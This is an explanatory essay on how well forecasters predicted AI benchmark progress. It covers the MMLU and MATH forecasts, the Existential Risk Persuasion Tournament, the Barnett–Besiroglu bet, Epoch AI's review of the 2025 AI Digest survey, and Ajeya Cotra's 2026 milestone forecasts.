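Forecasters were thus still waiting for competency months after o1 scored 91.8%, which was already above the estimated expert level. The question presumably required either a higher average or an additional condition, such as a minimum score in every subject. A minimum for each subject would be especially sensitive to errors in the test, because a model could answer every error-free virology question correctly and still fail virology.

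## How forecasters and commentators explained the error

Small prizes and Hypermind's cap on the width of forecasts may account for part of the MMLU error, but neither explains why the forecasts were too low rather than too high. Commentators have offered three explanations for the low forecasts: Hypermind's generalist forecasters knew too little about AI, nearly everyone underrated language models, or the trend was visible all along on a test that was easier than its reputation suggested.

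### Whether AI experts did better

The best evidence on whether knowledge of AI would have helped comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other sources of catastrophic risk. They worked through four stages and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that the institute hoped would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

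One of the 172 questions was about the best MMLU score in 2024. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the forecasts on this and three other AI questions with what had happened:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
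| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the real one. If so, the MMLU result was at about the 75th percentile of the experts' forecast, which is not unusual, and at about the 93rd percentile of the superforecasters' forecast.

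Steinhardt had reached a similar view in his 2023 review, before the 2024 results. He ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. XPT participants had made no forecasts for 2023, so he compared their 2024 forecasts with those of Metaculus users as of August 2023. The Metaculus users gave the best MMLU score a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance of exceeding the experts'. The superforecasters' 95th percentile must therefore have been close to the Metaculus median of 90.2%. The best score turned out to be close to that median, so this was a reasonable way to judge the XPT forecasts early.

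The experts' advantage may have come partly from following the news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% that summer. Steinhardt thought that the superforecasters had missed Minerva, which came out close to the deadline, and that the experts may have heard about it in time. The superforecasters later raised their MATH forecasts, and at least one participant cited the 2021 contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

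In 2022 Steinhardt thought that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did, but by 2023 he thought the XPT's experts had done fairly well, with medians close to his own. He attributed the change to selection and effort. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the XPT's experts had volunteered to write down numbers, with a little money at stake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, oversimplifies his view when it cites him as finding that AI experts and superforecasters alike systematically underestimated benchmark progress. The review recommends tracking the accuracy of each type of forecaster separately, which would help to show how the groups compare.

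Over all 38 questions with known answers, though, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst XPT groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts may still have had an advantage on AI questions, since most of the 38 were about other things, but the climate questions suggest that this advantage could reflect optimism about their own field rather than insight into language models. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were right to do so only for AI.

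The tournament was also not a very good way to pass on any useful knowledge the AI experts had. The expert sample was small and unusual. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only five domain experts answered one of the other AI questions. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details.

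Experts might not have forecast more accurately in 2021. Steinhardt, himself an expert, had found the crowd's forecasts surprisingly high. One Hypermind participant, however, thought the platform's forecasters were poorly informed and suspected that its display of the current score had lowered their guesses.

### A surprise to nearly everyone

Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker working on AI risk, argued in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that language models had surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. She relied on the benchmark contests and on two surveys of AI experts by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. The experts surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but language abilities arrived sooner than they expected, and game playing and robotics arrived later. Those surveyed in mid-2022 expected that AI would take years to write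 a high school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. Cotra judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

She also quoted prominent researchers. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, said the progress had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised. These statements are weak evidence, since people who expected the progress are less likely to be quoted.

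Cotra expected more surprises. Both XPT groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while she expected one to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the details found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. On Cotra's view, the discussion made the better-informed group's forecasts less accurate.

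If forecasters had underestimated AI progress in general, they should have underestimated it on other measures too. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested this for Open Philanthropy on the 69 Metaculus questions that had clear results. He calculated the percentile of each outcome in the forecast distribution, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and over all 69 questions they roughly did.

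However, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores while overestimating computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, although the evidence was weaker for economic indicators.

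One reading is that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged. Prieto doubted that the other measures were informative about AI progress. Some computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The biggest misses included image benchmarks as well as text ones.

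AI questions seem to have been hard for Metaculus users in general. On a scale where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range earns 0, the average score in the tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Metaculus replied to similar criticism in 2023 with an analysis of all its AI questions, in which its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. A smaller series of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, whose forecasters included AI safety experts, averaged 1.77. Expertise might explain the higher score, but the average covers eleven numerical questions that may have been easier.

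Cotra's claim therefore holds up best for benchmarks, though she granted that machine learning researchers had become better at forecasting them by mid-2022. The July 2022 Metaculus forecast for MMLU is another exception, since it was only 3.4 points too low.

### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, the month after Chinchilla's release, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high and offered to bet against it. In Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven events:

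- A model scores over 80% on every task in MMLU.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
- A model scores over 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
- An AI system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
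- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026. For 2030, they offered to risk $500 to win $1,500. The first bet was worth making if they had at least a 50% chance of being right, and the second if they had at least a 25% chance. They found one taker for each bet.

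After Minerva's MATH result that summer, Barnett downloaded the problems and found many of them routine. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the dataset as difficult, and had not noticed that the old record of 6.9% came from GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. By November he thought he would probably lose, and on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, he conceded. Besiroglu conceded in December.

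Barnett now thought that almost every item on the list had been a poor choice, and he stood by only the dishwashing robot. MMLU scores were on track to exceed 90% within a few years. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no sophisticated insight. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, and the computing threshold would be crossed within three and a half years if the existing trend continued.

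He also argued that scoring 80% on an MMLU task would not show great competence, because random guessing earns 25%. A reader objected that ordinary people score only about 35%. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is k + 0.25(1 − k), so a score of 80% corresponds to knowing about 73% of the answers. That is well short of mastery, but few people could do it across MMLU's 57 subjects.

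One commenter thought that GPT-4 had probably met the MMLU condition already. Barnett doubted it, since GPT-4's 86.4% was an average and the model could have scored below 80% on some tasks. If it had scored 60% in ten subjects, an average of 92% in the other 47 would have produced the same overall score. The errors in the virology questions made the condition even harder to meet, because a model that knew every correct answer would score only about 67% there.

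Barnett said he had not yet lost when he conceded. He thought he would very probably lose, and that if he won, it would be on a technicality.

He did not accept that losing the bet meant the original post was right. From the start he had seen a "huge gap" between good benchmark scores and a large effect on the economy, and had given himself less than a 50% chance of winning the 2030 bet. In two years, his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had still moved 23 years, from about 2070 to 2047. It was as late as 2047 partly because he expected delays from regulation, war or other causes.

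Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken his offer, because the trends now looked obvious to him. Their reluctance suggests that the trends were less obvious at the time, although people also had other reasons to decline. Several readers pointed out that anyone who expects a catastrophe has little use for winnings in 2030, and that someone who gives a claim a 30% chance need not take an even bet on a related claim.

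Failure to extend the trend explains some of the MMLU errors better than others. Hypermind's forecasters could have done much better in August 2022 by extending the trend in a straight line, but in 2021 there was hardly a trend to extend.

### How much a few results can prove

All three explanations are based on only a few results, many of them from related models. GPT-4, for example, set the MMLU record for 2023, and a fine-tuned version of it set the MATH record for the same date, so a delay at one company could have changed both records.

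In the XPT, the experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI better. If all four happened only because language models improved quickly, the ratio would be closer to 3 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer 3 to 1, because general improvements in language models helped on all four.

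A run of low forecasts does not mean that the next one should be higher. Individual XPT forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and did no better than a rule that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. A forecaster who had learned from MMLU to always predict above the trend would have done badly on hydrogen prices.

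### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later survey drew a very different crowd. For 2025, the organisation AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Of these, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

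| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a multiple of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
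| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |

The survey's forecasters did better than Hypermind's did in 2021, when the actual MMLU gain was 2.3 times the forecast gain. Epoch AI judged most of the median forecasts close, with Cybench as the exception. That judgment was a little generous to the OSWorld forecast, which was 12.6 points too low after a later correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. FrontierMath may have been easier to predict than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24% by the time the organisers updated the survey's figures.

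On Cybench, some forecasters had not extended the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to withhold high scores, because a model that does well at cybersecurity contests might attract scrutiny. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate.

This time the largest underestimate was of revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even from Epoch AI's better estimate of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem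 when only about 0.6% did. Revenue was therefore an exception to the pattern Prieto found, in which benchmark scores exceeded forecasts and wider effects fell short of them.

Cotra came third in that survey, and in January 2026 she published new forecasts for the year. One was about the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete half the time. By early March it already looked too low to her. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she scored ten others as of 13 August, with help from two AI models. For each of five fields she had chosen one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance:

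| Field | Task given 80% | Status in August | Task given 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising events | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
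| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A ten-hour text adventure of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

The mathematics paper was the clearest surprise. In the previous couple of months, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Several people told Cotra that the agents could not yet explain such work well enough to write the paper, but she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

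Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a crude count suggests they were close to schedule. Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). With about 60% of the period gone, two were clearly done and two more arguably were.

She did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme developments, such as AI taking over AI research. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.
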